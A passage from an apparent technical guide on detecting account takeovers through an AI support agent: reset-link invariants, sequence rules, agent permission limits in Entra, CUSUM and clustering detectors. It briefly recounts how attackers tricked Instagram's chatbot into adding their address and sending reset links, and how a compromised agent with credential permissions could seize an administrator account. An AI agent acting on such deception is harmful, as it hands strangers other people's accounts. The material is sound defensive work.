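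The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to logs about identifiable people whether or not the AI is high-risk. The main duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. This is normally the account service. A supplier that runs the agent on the service's behalf is usually a *processor* and must follow the service's instructions. The controller needs a legal basis for the log, may collect only the data that the log's purpose requires, and must protect that data.

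The GDPR doesn't set a general retention period in days. The controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, so it should be able to justify each retention period, for instance by showing how long account takeovers have gone unnoticed. This limit also applies to keyed hashes, which are still personal data for the service because it holds the key and can link each hash to an account.

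Users can also ask the service to erase their data. This right has exceptions, including for data that the service needs for legal claims, and the service may ask for more proof of identity when it has reasonable doubts about who sent the request. The exceptions and the identity check matter after a takeover, because a request from Maria's account may come from the thief, trying to get the evidence deleted.

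## Rules that check each change

A *fixed rule* is a condition that software checks on each change, or on a short sequence of changes, without first learning what is normal. Fixed rules should come first in a detection system because they work from the day a service launches and can flag the first illegitimate change. A method that counts changes can't detect a problem until there are enough illegitimate changes to noticeably affect the count.

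### Invariants and risk rules

An *invariant* is a condition that every legitimate change meets. For example, if a service is designed to send reset links only to addresses on the account, a link sent anywhere else points to a fault or a deception. The software can refuse any change that breaks an invariant, because no honest user needs that change.

A *risk rule* describes something that thieves do more often than owners, such as using a device that is new to the account. Owners do it too, so a match is a good reason to ask for more proof, but it doesn't show that a theft occurred.

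The same condition can be an invariant at one service and a risk rule at another. According to Meta, Instagram's recovery tool should never have sent a link to an address that wasn't on the account. The example service deliberately sends 200 such links a day, out of 100,000 account changes. If a rule flags all 200 and one of them goes to a thief, the false alarm rate is only about 0.2%, but precision is just 0.5%, and staff would read 199 false alarms for each theft.

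Before using a supposed invariant to block changes, the team should test it on old log entries. Each entry that violates it will be either a fault or theft that nobody noticed, or a legitimate case that nobody thought of, such as an employee correcting a mistyped address by hand.

### Where a reset link goes

The following rule, in pseudocode, suits a service with Instagram's intended design.

```
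before any password reset link goes out:

    dest    = keyed_hash(standard_form(message.recipient))
    history = contact_points(link.account, at = link.requested_at)

    if history is unavailable:
        refuse; alert("destination check not run")

    else if no entry in history has
            hash == dest, verified == yes, removed_at == empty:
        refuse; alert("reset link to an address not on the account")

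    else if that entry's added_at is less than 24 hours
            before link.requested_at:
        send; flag("reset link to a recently added address")

    else:
        send
```

As Meta describes the breach, the stranger supplies an address that was never on the account. Because the address doesn't match, the rule blocks the first link.

In the attackers' video, the chatbot adds the new address to the account before the reset, so the rule may find a match. If it does, it flags the reset link because the address is only seconds old, but the link is still sent. Preventing this requires a second invariant, applied one step earlier, that nobody can add or replace a contact point without proof tied to something already on the account. For the same reason, `verified` has to mean that someone entitled to use the account approved the address, not just that someone read back a code sent there.

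The rule needs these fields:

- the account's permanent number
- the keyed hash of the recipient's address, with its key version
- the time of the request
- every contact point's dates of addition and removal, and how the service verified it

The session identifier and code path don't affect the verdict, but the alert should include them for the investigator. The rule must look up the contact points as they stood at the time of the request, not as they stand when it runs.

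The rule also has to run outside the recovery code. A rule inside the faulty path could fail along with it, and a rule that reads the path's own "comparison passed" entry would repeat the path's mistake. The mail system is a better place because every emailed link goes through it, whichever path created the link. There, the rule can itself compare the outgoing message's recipient with the history in the accounts database. It should share as little code as possible with the recovery flow, because if both use the same faulty function to standardize addresses, both may accept the wrong address.

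Meta plans to repair the check that runs at Instagram's "recovery entry point" before a reset begins. That repair is necessary, but any other entry point would need its own check. A rule in the mail system covers every entry point, as long as the reset links are sent by email.

### When the owner has lost the old mailbox

Suppose Maria registered with her employer's email address and has since left the job. She needs a reset link sent to an address the service has never seen, which the rule above does not allow. To help her, the service has to treat the unfamiliar address as a sign of risk and ask for other proof. She could enter a saved recovery code, read back a code sent to the phone number on file, or approve the request on a device where she is still signed in.

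The branch for an unfamiliar address then becomes:

```
    if link.proof is of a type accepted for recovery
       and ordinary code checked it, with the result "passed"
       and link.proof.account == link.account
       and the proof does not rely on dest:
        send; flag("reset link to a new address, other proof given")
    else:
        refuse; alert("new address without independent proof")
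```

This restores the invariant that the service sends no link to a new address without independent proof. The second line excludes proof that only the language model found convincing. The third catches a requester who proves ownership of one account and opens another, as De Ceukelaire did in one of his tests. The fourth excludes a code sent to the new address.

The rule can still make both kinds of error. A thief with a stolen recovery code gets the link, which is why the rule still flags it. If Maria has lost both her phone and her recovery code, the rule blocks her even though she owns the account. She would need a slower route, such as a hold with notices sent to her old address.

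### Rules for sequences

Some changes look harmless until another one follows. The time windows and limits in this table are invented starting values.

| Sequence | Window | What a thief gains | Who else does this |
|---|---|---|---|
| New contact point, then password reset | 24 hours | The reset link arrives at the thief's address | An owner who changes email provider and has forgotten the password |
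| Password reset, then removal of a login factor | 24 hours | The owner's phone no longer works for signing in | An owner whose phone was stolen |
| Reactivation of an account unused for 90 days, then a new permission | 7 days | Wide access through an account that nobody watches | An employee who returns from parental leave to a different job |
| One new address added to three or more accounts | 30 days | One mailbox controls all the accounts | A parent who manages the children's accounts, or an agency that runs its clients' pages |

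All four are risk rules. The second flags actions that a careful owner should take after a theft, so the response has to depend on other evidence, such as whether the reset link went to an address that had been on the account for years.

These rules have to check every change to the account, including those made without AI. A thief might ask the AI support agent to change the email address, then use the ordinary settings page to remove the phone number. A rule that checks only AI-initiated changes would apply to the first step but miss the second.

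The software also has to recheck a sequence when a log entry arrives late. Even then, a thief can avoid the rule on shared addresses by using a new mailbox each time.

A longer window catches more thieves who wait, but it also flags more legitimate owners. MITRE's *Account Manipulation Behavior Chain Detection* (2025) leaves the window adjustable for this kind of rule and gives the example of five minutes between a suspicious program starting on a Windows computer and a change to an account. Five minutes is too short for account recovery, because an owner may not read a warning for hours. A team can choose a window for each rule by running the rule over a month of old entries with several values and counting the alerts each value produces.

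### Account rules in answer set programming

In *Logic-Driven Cybersecurity*, Li, Zuo and Gupta (2025) wrote detection rules in answer set programming, a method in which people state rules and facts as logic and a program called a solver works out what follows. One of their two account rules flags any new administrator account. The other, much like the dormant-account rule in the table, flags the reactivation of an account on a list of dormant accounts.

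The method uses *negation as failure*, which treats a statement as false if the solver can't prove it. This is useful when the sign of a fault is a missing log entry. For example, a service could write a rule that fires when a reset link goes out and the log has no entry showing that the address comparison for that link passed.

The evaluation provides little evidence about account takeovers. Li and colleagues ran their rules on 2,000 log entries from one Linux server, covering 263.9 days, an average of fewer than eight entries a day. The data has no labels showing which entries came from real attacks, so they couldn't measure precision or count missed attacks. They set out to compare their method with traditional ones but report no comparison.

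The solver flagged repeated failed logins, defined as five within ten minutes from the same network address. It also flagged ordinary users who opened sessions with full administrator rights. Many of those were system accounts called "cyrus" and "news", which were probably running scheduled tasks.

Neither account rule produced an alert. The log may have contained no changes that matched either rule, or the solver may have lacked the list of dormant accounts that the second rule needs. The paper shows that people can write account rules clearly and trace each alert to its cause, but gives no evidence that the rules catch thieves.

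If the list is missing, the dormant-account rule never raises an alert. A missing log entry, however, would make the address-comparison rule raise a false alarm. A service should therefore have a separate alert for missing data, like the "destination check not run" alert in the reset rule.

### Limits on the agent's own permissions

The rules so far check what an agent did to an account. Another rule should check what the agent is able to do, because an agent that can change every user's login factors puts every account at risk if someone deceives or takes over the agent.

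Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (6 July 2026) reports that administrators could give an agent identity in Microsoft Entra permissions whose names begin with `UserAuthMethod-`. These permissions let the agent change the credentials of any user in the *tenant* (the organisation's directory).

Microsoft's guidance on authorization suggests that this shouldn't be possible. Microsoft tells administrators that agents can't have write access or control across a whole tenant. But Microsoft's published list of blocked permissions, as of January 2026, shows how the gap could arise. The list includes the broad permission `UserAuthenticationMethod.ReadWrite.All` but none that begins with `UserAuthMethod-`. A narrower permission of that kind is enough for at least one dangerous operation, creating a Temporary Access Pass, which is a short-lived code that a user can sign in with. Microsoft's *New-MgUserAuthenticationTemporaryAccessPassMethod*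 accepts either the broad permission or `UserAuthMethod-TAP.ReadWrite.All` for this operation.

In an earlier post in the same series, Datadog Security Labs described a test agent that held such a permission to help locked-out users. It showed that an attacker who controlled the agent could take over an administrator's account.

Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) supports the wider pattern. The tester tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, and Entra blocked 97 and allowed 944. Most of the 944 may be harmless, but some had much the same effect as a blocked one. For example, Entra blocked `Application.ReadWrite.All` but allowed `Application.ReadUpdate.All`, which also lets an agent add credentials to applications. Compass lists six allowed Microsoft Graph permissions that it considers dangerous. The `UserAuthMethod-` group isn't among them,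 so the test doesn't independently confirm Datadog's finding.

There is good evidence that the finding held in early July 2026. No known public test has confirmed or contradicted it since, and Microsoft says that the list of allowed permissions will change. An administrator can check by trying to grant the permission to an agent in a test tenant. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, Entra refuses a blocked permission with an HTTP 400 error. Even if Entra refuses, agents may still hold permissions they received earlier, so the administrator should also list what each agent holds now.

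A rule that copied Microsoft's block list would have the same gap. It is safer to write down the few permissions that each agent needs and alert on any others:

```
effective = permissions granted to the agent directly
          + permissions that its blueprint allows it to inherit
            and that the blueprint principal holds

if effective contains anything not on approved_list(agent):
    alert("agent has an unapproved permission")
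```

The *blueprint principal* is the record of an agent's blueprint in a particular tenant. Inherited permissions, the second part of the sum, are easy to overlook. Compass Security found that they don't show up on the agent identity itself. The identity security company Semperis found that the stable version of Microsoft's programming interface leaves them out, while the beta version includes them. The rule should run after every grant and once a day. It will also fire when an administrator gives an agent a new duty and forgets to update the approved list.

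A second rule should flag new credentials on a blueprint, since anyone who holds one can act as every agent built from that blueprint. Entra logs the addition as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management", and Datadog Security Labs recommends monitoring that event. Replacing an expiring certificate or adding a credential to an ordinary application will produce the same event. If another company publishes the blueprint, its credentials are in that company's tenant, and the customer's log won't show the addition.

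Semperis points out that Microsoft built the user accounts for agents on top of its ordinary user accounts, so every code path that handles users has to apply the special limits for agents separately. In tests, Semperis could assign 3 of 32 privileged roles to agents' user accounts, although Microsoft's documentation rules out privileged administrator roles for them.

### MITRE ATT&CK technique T1098

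MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of attackers' methods, maintained by the non-profit MITRE. Security teams label their rules with its technique numbers to compare products and find gaps. The closest entry for these rules is T1098, which MITRE's *Account Manipulation* defines as any action that preserves or modifies an attacker's access to a compromised account, such as changing credentials or permission groups.

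| Rule | Fit with T1098 |
|---|---|
| Reset link to an address not on the account | Weak, because the stranger doesn't have the account yet |
| New contact point, then reset | Good if the thief is already signed in, weak if a support agent makes the change for a stranger |
| Reset, then removal of a login factor | Good, because the change preserves the thief's access |
| Dormant account, then a new permission | Good; sub-technique T1098.003, additional cloud roles, if the permission is a cloud role |
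| One new address on several accounts | Good once the thief has control of the accounts |
| Unapproved permission on an agent | Good if an attacker granted it; otherwise it is a weakness that an attacker could use later |
| New credential on a blueprint | Good if an attacker added it |

These matches are weak because the text of T1098, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, requires the attacker to already have sufficient permissions to change accounts. A stranger who writes to a support agent has no such permissions and relies on the agent's. A team that labels the Instagram breach only as T1098 would group it with attacks by people who already had access, and could overlook the recovery flow where the breach began.

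MITRE's *User Account Management* recommends that low-privilege accounts have no permission to modify accounts. For a support agent, this rule must also apply to the requester, because the agent's own login needs that permission to do its work.

The permission rule could also check for roles given to accounts outside the company's tenant. MITRE's *Account Manipulation* (T1098.003, 2020) notes that attackers sometimes give roles to such accounts, and a rule that checks only changes to the company's own accounts would miss those grants.

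### How rules go out of date

A rule detects only the conditions that someone thought to include, and those depend on how the service worked when the rule was written. If the example service starts sending reset links through a messaging app, the rule in its mail system doesn't check them. The log contains no error, and the number of alerts stays at zero, just as it would if nothing were wrong.

Permissions change in the same way. Microsoft's *What's new* announces separate permissions for each login method, including passwords, phones and Temporary Access Passes. It is unclear whether these came before or after the block list for agents, but any list of forbidden names does not cover permissions the supplier adds later.

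A working invariant normally raises no alerts, so the team has to test it. Someone should attempt a forbidden change on a test account through every code path, and check that the service refuses it and that the alert arrives. They should do this whenever a recovery flow changes and at regular intervals in between. A new recovery method shouldn't launch until it has passed this test.

Rules like these catch only the conditions someone has written into them. A thief who has stolen Maria's recovery code can use it to add a new address, wait 25 hours, reset the password and leave her phone number in place. None of the rules above would stop him, and he might raise only one flag, which honest owners also raise every day.

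## Detecting unusual numbers and groups of changes

A thief who uses a stolen recovery code on one account may not trigger any fixed rule. If thieves do this to fifty accounts in a day, detectors can look for the rise in that kind of change, or for a device or mail provider that the fifty changes may share.

The example service, which has 100,000 account changes and sends 200 reset links to new addresses a day, illustrates this. All counts, limits and attack sizes given for it below are invented.

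### Which counts to track

Suppose thieves trigger 50 extra reset links a day, all through the little-used fallback recovery path. How easily the service can detect the extra links depends on which changes it counts together.

| What the service counts | Ordinary day | With 50 thefts | Rise in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All account changes | 100,000 | 100,050 | 0.16 |
| Changes for people who are not signed in | 10,000 | 10,050 | 0.5 |
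| Reset links to new addresses | 200 | 250 | 3.5 |
| The same links, fallback path only | 4 | 54 | 25 |

The standard deviation measures how far a count usually strays from its average. The table is based on the assumption that users make requests independently of each other and at a steady rate. Daily counts then follow a *Poisson distribution*, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the average. The standard deviation is about 14 for an average of 200 and about 316 for an average of 100,000, so 50 thefts are too few to stand out from the ordinary variation in a total of 100,000.

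A service should therefore keep separate baselines by change type, tool, code path and agent version. Separating by agent version lets the service compare versions on the same day. If a new version handles a fifth of the chats, it should send about 40 of the 200 links. If it sends 90 while the old version sends its usual 160, a busy day can't explain the difference, because it would have raised both numbers. An attack that works equally well on both versions won't show up in this comparison.

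The service can divide its counts only so finely. Ten change types, four tools, five paths and three versions make 600 combinations. If each combination raises one false alarm a year, staff get more than one a day. Small counts also make the usual limit of three standard deviations above the average unreliable. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring factory processes, gives an example with an average of 1.88 faults per sample. The usual limit would raise a false alarm about every 79 samples, compared with about every 740 if the counts followed a normal distribution. For a path with four links a day, the service should calculate the limit from the Poisson distribution instead, or have someone look at every link.

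### The cumulative sum test

A limit on each day's count can miss a modest rise that lasts, because each day may stay below the limit. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excess instead:

`S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + count - k)`

The service alerts when *S* exceeds a chosen level *h*. The reference value *k* lies between the normal average and the raised average that the service wants to catch. The chapter gives a formula for it, published by Lucas in 1985. For a normal average of 200 and a raised one of 250:

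`k = (250 - 200) / ln(250 / 200) = 224.07`

The break-even count is 224 links a day. A higher count is more probable if the average is 250 than if it is 200, and a lower count is more probable if the average is still 200. The running sum never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset the high counts from a later attack and hide it.

With *k* at 224 and *h* at 40, five days might look like this. The attack starts on day 4.

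| Day | Links | Links minus 224 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | -17 | 0 |
| 2 | 192 | -32 | 0 |
| 3 | 231 | +7 | 7 |
| 4 | 246 | +22 | 29 |
| 5 | 258 | +34 | 63: alert |

The usual limit of three standard deviations above the average, about 242 links, would have raised an alert on day 4, a day sooner than this CUSUM. But that limit raises a false alarm about every year and a half, while the CUSUM averages more than a century between false alarms. A simple limit with false alarms that rare would have to be about 260 links, too high to catch the counts of 246 and 258.

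At an average of 250 links, the sum rises by 26 a day and usually passes 40 on the second day. The next table gives approximate times for attacks of other sizes, assuming Poisson counts and a sum that starts at zero.

| Average links a day | Thefts a day | Average daily change before the floor at zero | Average time to an alert | Accounts lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | -24 | More than a century | None |
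| 210 | 10 | -14 | About two years | About 7,000 |
| 225 | 25 | +1 | About 12 days | About 300 |
| 250 | 50 | +26 | About 2 days | About 110 |
| 650 | 450 | +426 | The first day | Up to 450 |

The test effectively misses the attack with 10 thefts a day, which causes the most damage. The sum keeps falling back to zero, so an alert comes only when chance produces a few busy days in a row.

A second test designed to detect an average of 210 would do better. Its reference value is 205, and with an alert level of 100 it would detect the 10 daily thefts after about three weeks, when the thieves had taken about 190 accounts. It would raise a false alarm roughly once in three years. But the test only works if the service has measured its normal average very precisely. If the true average is 206 instead of 200, the sum drifts upwards even without an attack.

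At the other extreme, Meta's figures for the Instagram breach allow an average of up to about 450 extra links a day. The example service would detect this on the first day because 450 is more than double its normal count. Meta has not published its own normal count, so we can't conclude that Instagram would have detected the breach as quickly.

For an attack that large, a plain limit may be quicker than a CUSUM. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the example of a process that averages four faults per sample. If the average rises to five, the CUSUM takes about 30 samples to raise an alert and a plain limit takes 73. If it rises to ten, the CUSUM takes 2.6 samples and the plain limit takes 2.4. The chapter recommends using both together. The example service could add a limit of 25 links an hour, about three times the hourly average. If 450 thefts were spread evenly over the day,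 the hourly total would usually exceed that limit within two hours, while a CUSUM updated at midnight could not raise an alert until the day ended.

These methods use existing mathematics. ISO's *Control charts* (2021) sets an international standard for CUSUM charts and covers counts as well as measurements. Knoth's *pois.cusum.arl* documents a function in the statistics language R that a team can use to calculate the time between false alarms for its own settings.

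### When ordinary days vary more than expected

Real users don't act independently. When a mail provider has an outage or a phone update signs people out, many users lose access at once. Counts then vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which statisticians call *overdispersion*.

Suppose the example service still averages 200 links a day, but with a standard deviation of 40 instead of 14. A day with more than 264 links triggers an alert even if the sum starts at zero. Under the Poisson assumption, that should almost never happen on an ordinary day. But 264 is now only 1.6 standard deviations above average, and about one ordinary day in twenty exceeds it. Because the sum also carries over from day to day, there would be a false alarm about every two weeks.

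*Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) demonstrates the mistake of choosing the wrong model, using a standard example of 200 particle counts. It fits a Poisson distribution to the first 50 counts and monitors the other 150. Every chart raises several alarms, which show that the Poisson model doesn't suit the data but give little information about the process itself.

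Before setting a limit, a team can check whether daily counts vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts by dividing the variance of past counts (the square of the standard deviation) by their average. Poisson counts give a ratio near 1. With a variance of 1,600 and an average of 200, the ratio is 8, so limits based on the Poisson distribution would be far too tight.

The team can then raise the alert level, but this slows detection. With a standard deviation of 40, an alert level of about 140 reduces false alarms to roughly one a year. The test then needs about six days to detect a rise to 250 links, and the thieves take about 300 accounts instead of 110.

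*Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data and their application* (2024) describes a correction by Laney that widens the limits of a standard count chart to allow for the extra variation. According to the paper, the corrected limits are equally far above and below the average, but overdispersed counts can be heavily skewed to the right. A service with occasional very busy days would therefore still get more false alarms than it planned for. *Stein EWMA Control Charts for Count Processes* (2024) proposes charts that a team can tune to detect overdispersion itself, including in counts where one day's value depends on the day before. These charts could help detect a thief who makes changes in bursts without raising the average much.

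### Weekly cycles and product launches

Some of the extra variation is predictable, and the service can remove it. Suppose the example service averages 260 links on Mondays, 150 on Saturdays and 200 a day over the whole week. With a single baseline, almost two Mondays in five would trigger a false alert, while fifty thefts on a Saturday would bring the count to only 200, which looks normal.

The reference value should instead follow the day's expected count. To detect a 25% rise, it is 1.12 times that count:

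| Day | Expected links | Reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 260 | 291 |
| Saturday | 150 | 168 |
| Average day | 200 | 224 |

Now 50 thefts on a Saturday add about 32 to the sum instead of lowering it. Public holidays and paydays may need their own expected counts.

A product launch is harder because there is no earlier launch of the same product to learn from. If the service opens account recovery in a new country, the number of reset links will rise for legitimate reasons. The service can track the share of recovery requests that end in a link to a new address, which should stay roughly the same even if a launch doubles the requests. That share can still rise for legitimate reasons, for example when a mail provider closes and thousands of users need a new address at once.

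Alerts should stay on during the launch of a new recovery flow, because that is where an unknown fault is most likely to be. The threshold should be the expected rise in account changes, written down before the launch. Someone outside the launch team should approve the figure, since the team has a reason to set it too high.

### Baselines learned during an attack

A detector that learns what is normal from past data will also treat any attack in that data as normal. If 50 of the 250 links a day were thefts while the service collected its baseline, the detector will treat 250 a day as normal. The thieves can then continue at the same rate without triggering an alert.

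The Instagram breach began less than a month after Meta started rolling out its assistant. A tool abused that early has almost no clean history. Even a full month without an attack gives an imprecise average. With Poisson counts averaging 200 links a day, a 30-day average is typically off by about 2.6 links, and reducing that error to one link takes 200 days. The standard deviation can be wrong too. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, when engineers estimate it from a small set of earlier samples, about half of the estimates are too low, which makes the limits too tight.

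Baselines that update themselves carry a different risk, which is that a thief may avoid an alert by increasing the thefts slowly. Suppose the service moves its baseline each day by a tenth of the difference between the new count and the old baseline. A thief takes one account on the first day, two on the second, and one more each day. The baseline stays about 10 links below the count, which is less than the margin the CUSUM allows. After 100 days the thief is taking 100 accounts a day and has taken 5,050 in total, probably without an alert. The service should therefore also compare each count with a fixed baseline from an earlier period, and a person should approve every permanent change to that fixed baseline.

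For a new tool, there are several substitutes for clean history:

- **Ask a sample of owners.** Staff contact them through a phone number or address that was on the account long before the change. If 50 of 250 links were thefts, a random sample of 20 would include at least one theft about 99% of the time. Some owners won't answer, so staff need to start with a larger list.
- **Launch in stages.** If only a tenth of users can reach the new tool at first, the rest provide a comparison for the same days.
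- **Use the old process.** Human support staff may have years of records on how often owners needed a new address. The AI tool will probably attract more requests because it is faster, so this gives only a rough guide.

A fall in the count can also expose an old attack. The same CUSUM can run downwards, adding 224 minus each day's count. If the links drop from 250 a day to 200 just after engineers repair a recovery flow, that sum passes 40 in about two days. The repair may have stopped thefts that were included in the baseline, so the service should review the earlier links. It can also restart the upward sum at 20 instead of zero to detect a failed repair sooner. In the chapter's standard example, this head start cuts the average time to detect a rise of one standard deviation from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 samples to 430.

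### Linking accounts by what their changes share

Ten thefts a day barely raise a daily count of 200 changes, but the thefts may be linked. Thieves who work at scale reuse computers, networks and mailboxes because new ones take money and effort. A detector can link any two accounts whose changes share one of these within a set time, then look for groups with many links.

| Account | Provider of the new address | Requester's device | Time |
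|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | mailbox.example | d-18 | 09:14 |
| 5120 | mailbox.example | d-18 | 09:31 |
| 6033 | post.example | d-18 | 09:52 |
| 7708 | mailbox.example | d-40 | 10:05 |

In this invented case, accounts 4471, 5120 and 6033 share device d-18. Account 7708 uses a different device but shares a mail provider with 4471 and 5120. Five of the six possible pairs are linked, so the group is *dense*. A chain of four accounts, each linked only to the next, would have three links. Chains often join strangers. For example, one person may share an office network with a colleague, who uses the same small mail provider as a cousin.

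A shared detail is stronger evidence that accounts are connected when the detail is rare. Millions of people use the largest mail providers, so two new addresses at one of them are not evidence of a connection. A small provider used by one person in 1,000 should appear about 0.2 times among the day's 200 links, and three appearances in a day would happen by chance only about once in 900 days. But if there are 1,000 providers of that size, this will happen by chance at one of them about once a day. The detector should therefore usually require another shared detail, such as a device, before it treats the accounts as a group.

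Each kind of link has its own weakness.

| Shared detail | Honest users who share it | How a thief avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail provider | Customers of the same small company | Uses a large provider |
| Device | Families, libraries, staff who help customers | Resets the browser or imitates a new device |
| Network address | Offices, universities, mobile networks | Changes the exit point of a VPN |
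| Timing | Anyone affected by the same outage | Spreads the requests over days |

Because the Instagram attackers used VPNs, their requests for targets in different cities would have come from different network addresses. A detector that groups requests only by network could miss that one person made them all. A shared device or mail provider might still connect the requests.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

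*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the best-documented use of grouping at this scale, a system called SynchroTrap that ran at Facebook and Instagram. SynchroTrap looked for fake and stolen accounts that acted together, for example to upload spam photos or sell followers.

The method has five steps:

1. The system separates the data by activity, such as logging in or uploading photos, because accounts that cooperate in one activity may behave independently in another.
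2. It reduces each action to a user, a time, and one object that the attacker can't cheaply vary. For logins this object is the network address. For Instagram follows it is the account followed.
3. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen close together, for instance within an hour.
4. For each pair of users, the system divides the matched actions by all of their distinct actions over a period such as a week. If one user has ten actions, another has eight, and six match, the similarity is 6 / (10 + 8 - 6) = 0.5.
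5. It keeps the pairs above a chosen similarity and treats all users connected through such pairs as one group. It then discards small groups. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost every account in groups above that size turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security specialists inspected random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious in each of the five activities. Logins are the closest of the five to account takeover. SynchroTrap flagged about 564,000 accounts for their logins, and Facebook's other detectors had missed about 552,000 of them.

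These are strong results for large campaigns, though two of the four authors worked at Facebook and the company kept the exact settings secret. The inspections measured only how often the flagged accounts were malicious, so they can't show how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

SynchroTrap needs adapting for account changes. It relies on repeated actions, but most people recover an account once. If two strangers in the same office each reset a password within the same hour, and do nothing else of that kind all week, all of their actions match and their similarity is 1, the maximum. The minimum group size of 200 is also too large. It equals the example service's entire daily count of links to new addresses, and a thief who takes 30 accounts would never be detected as a group. A service would have to lower the minimum and accept that more innocent groups would be flagged.

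Speed is another limit of SynchroTrap. Its daily jobs each took a few hours and its weekly jobs up to about 15 hours, on 200 machines with 2014 technology. Hardware is faster now, but the method still has to wait for several similar actions before it can compare them. Cao and colleagues say that it does not work in real time. They suggest using the groups it finds to build faster detectors, for instance by blocking the devices and network addresses that a group used.

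Cao and colleagues also looked at the details that malicious accounts shared. The accounts' contact email addresses came from many providers, mainly large ones such as Yahoo, Hotmail and Gmail, and they concluded that the provider alone is not a reliable sign. Network addresses were also weak evidence, because more than 100,000 people a day logged in through some of them. They suggest also comparing browser cookies, which would come closer to identifying the device.

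Attackers can evade the system by spreading their actions over more time or more network addresses. The paper's mathematical limit on how many accounts could use one address without detection is too loose to be useful, since with one-hour windows over a week it is more than 10^49 accounts. Its better argument is that slower attacks that need more machines earn less money, though this argument is weaker for a thief who needs only a few valuable usernames.

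### Grouping methods after SynchroTrap

LinkedIn's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) separates two tasks that SynchroTrap combines. It first groups accounts that share one or more characteristics, then scores each group as benign or malicious. This suits account recovery because you can't tell from a group's size alone whether a family or a thief is resetting the accounts. The score could use what happened after the changes. Families usually keep their old phone numbers on the accounts, so theft is much more likely if someone removes the phone number from nine of ten accounts within an hour of the reset.

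*Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) presents FraudTrap, which also groups accounts that act at similar times. One of its tests, fairly close to account changes, used the network range, first digits of the phone number and time of 26,000 registrations at a large online shop. The fraud labels came from watching the accounts for several months. FraudTrap separated the fraudulent groups more clearly than two older methods, Fraudar and CrossSpot. But about 10,000 of the 26,000 accounts were fraudulent. Thieves would normally make up a far smaller share of the accounts in a recovery flow, so groups of them would be much harder to find.

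A different approach groups accounts by their role. *Multilayer Block Models for Exploratory Analysis of Computer Event Logs* (2022) sorts the users in a set of login records into thirteen groups according to which computers they use and how. Two of the groups consisted mostly of anonymous logins, and testers had used many of the named accounts in those two groups for a simulated attack. A service could group its agents the same way. If a support agent's login starts to behave like an administrator's, someone should investigate.

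These works show that grouping can be effective, but none tested it on thefts through account recovery, so how well it would work there is unknown.

### Outlier scores and supervised models

Counting and grouping changes can detect illegitimate ones only when there are many of them. A model can also score each change separately, using details such as the device's history, the age of the contact point and the time since the last reset.

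An *isolation forest* does this without examples of theft. It picks a detail at random, such as the age of the device on the account, and splits the changes at a random value. It repeats this until each change is alone. A change with an unusual combination of details tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a common one. The forest averages the number of splits over many random trees and gives changes with low averages a high outlier score.

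A *supervised model* is trained on past changes that people have labelled as theft or legitimate. It learns which combinations of details distinguish the two, then estimates the probability that each new change is theft.

| | Isolation forest | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Past changes without labels, preferably with few thefts | Hundreds or thousands of confirmed thefts, and legitimate changes |
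| Explanation given | How unusual the change is, but not why that matters | A probability; extra software can list the details that raised it |
| Attacks likely missed | Thefts that look like ordinary recoveries, or that are numerous enough to look common | New methods that differ from the labelled thefts |
| Typical false alarm | An honest user in a rare situation | An honest user who resembles past victims' thieves |

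The isolation forest has a basic weakness in account recovery, because unusual recoveries can be legitimate. An owner who has lost a phone, moved abroad and changed mail provider will get a higher score than a thief who has copied the owner's city and waits a day between steps. The forest also misses an attack once it is large enough, although a count of changes would reveal it immediately. If a script steals 500 accounts in nearly identical ways, each theft has 499 close neighbours and takes many splits to isolate, so it gets a low score.

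Supervised models avoid some of this because they learn which unusual details matter, but they need labelled thefts, which are scarce. If one of the example service's 200 daily links is a theft, a year of 73,000 links yields 365 labelled thefts only if every owner complains and staff confirm every case. Thefts that nobody reports stay in the data as legitimate changes, so the model learns to accept them. Labels also arrive late, sometimes weeks after the change. Cao and colleagues wrote in 2014 that trained classifiers work on known features and may miss accounts with unknown ones. A new recovery tool has no labelled thefts, so for the first months its operators can use only fixed rules, counts and perhaps an isolation forest.

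If thefts are rare, most alerts will be false whichever model a service uses, so the service should use the score to choose which changes to check further, rather than to close accounts automatically.

### Testing a model without misleading results

Recent studies offer little direct evidence on how these models perform on account changes. Li and colleagues' 2025 test of logic rules used a server log without attack labels, and Hoang's 2026 simulation used artificial health-data logs. Hendel's *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) uses seven datasets, none of which contains logins or account changes. "Identity" in that paper means which patient, hard drive or mortgage a record came from.

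The paper is still useful for anyone testing a model because it measures how much a badly divided dataset can inflate the result. Hendel uses AUC, a common score equal to the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In the main experiment, models predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the records of intensive-care patients. Hendel compared raw measurements with data in which the patient's last known value replaced each missing one. Filling in the data seemed to improve the score by 0.163 when records from the same patient appeared in both the training and the test data, but by 0.046 when the test contained only new patients. The filled values had made patients easier to recognise, so the models could rely partly on what they had learned about each patient instead of on signs of sepsis.

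The same could happen with accounts. A thief may make five changes to Maria's account. If three go into the training data and two into the test, the model can score well by recognising the account. If the detector has to work on new victims, all changes to one account should go into the same set. All accounts taken by the same group of thieves should also go into one set, or the test will measure only whether the model recognises a group it has already seen.

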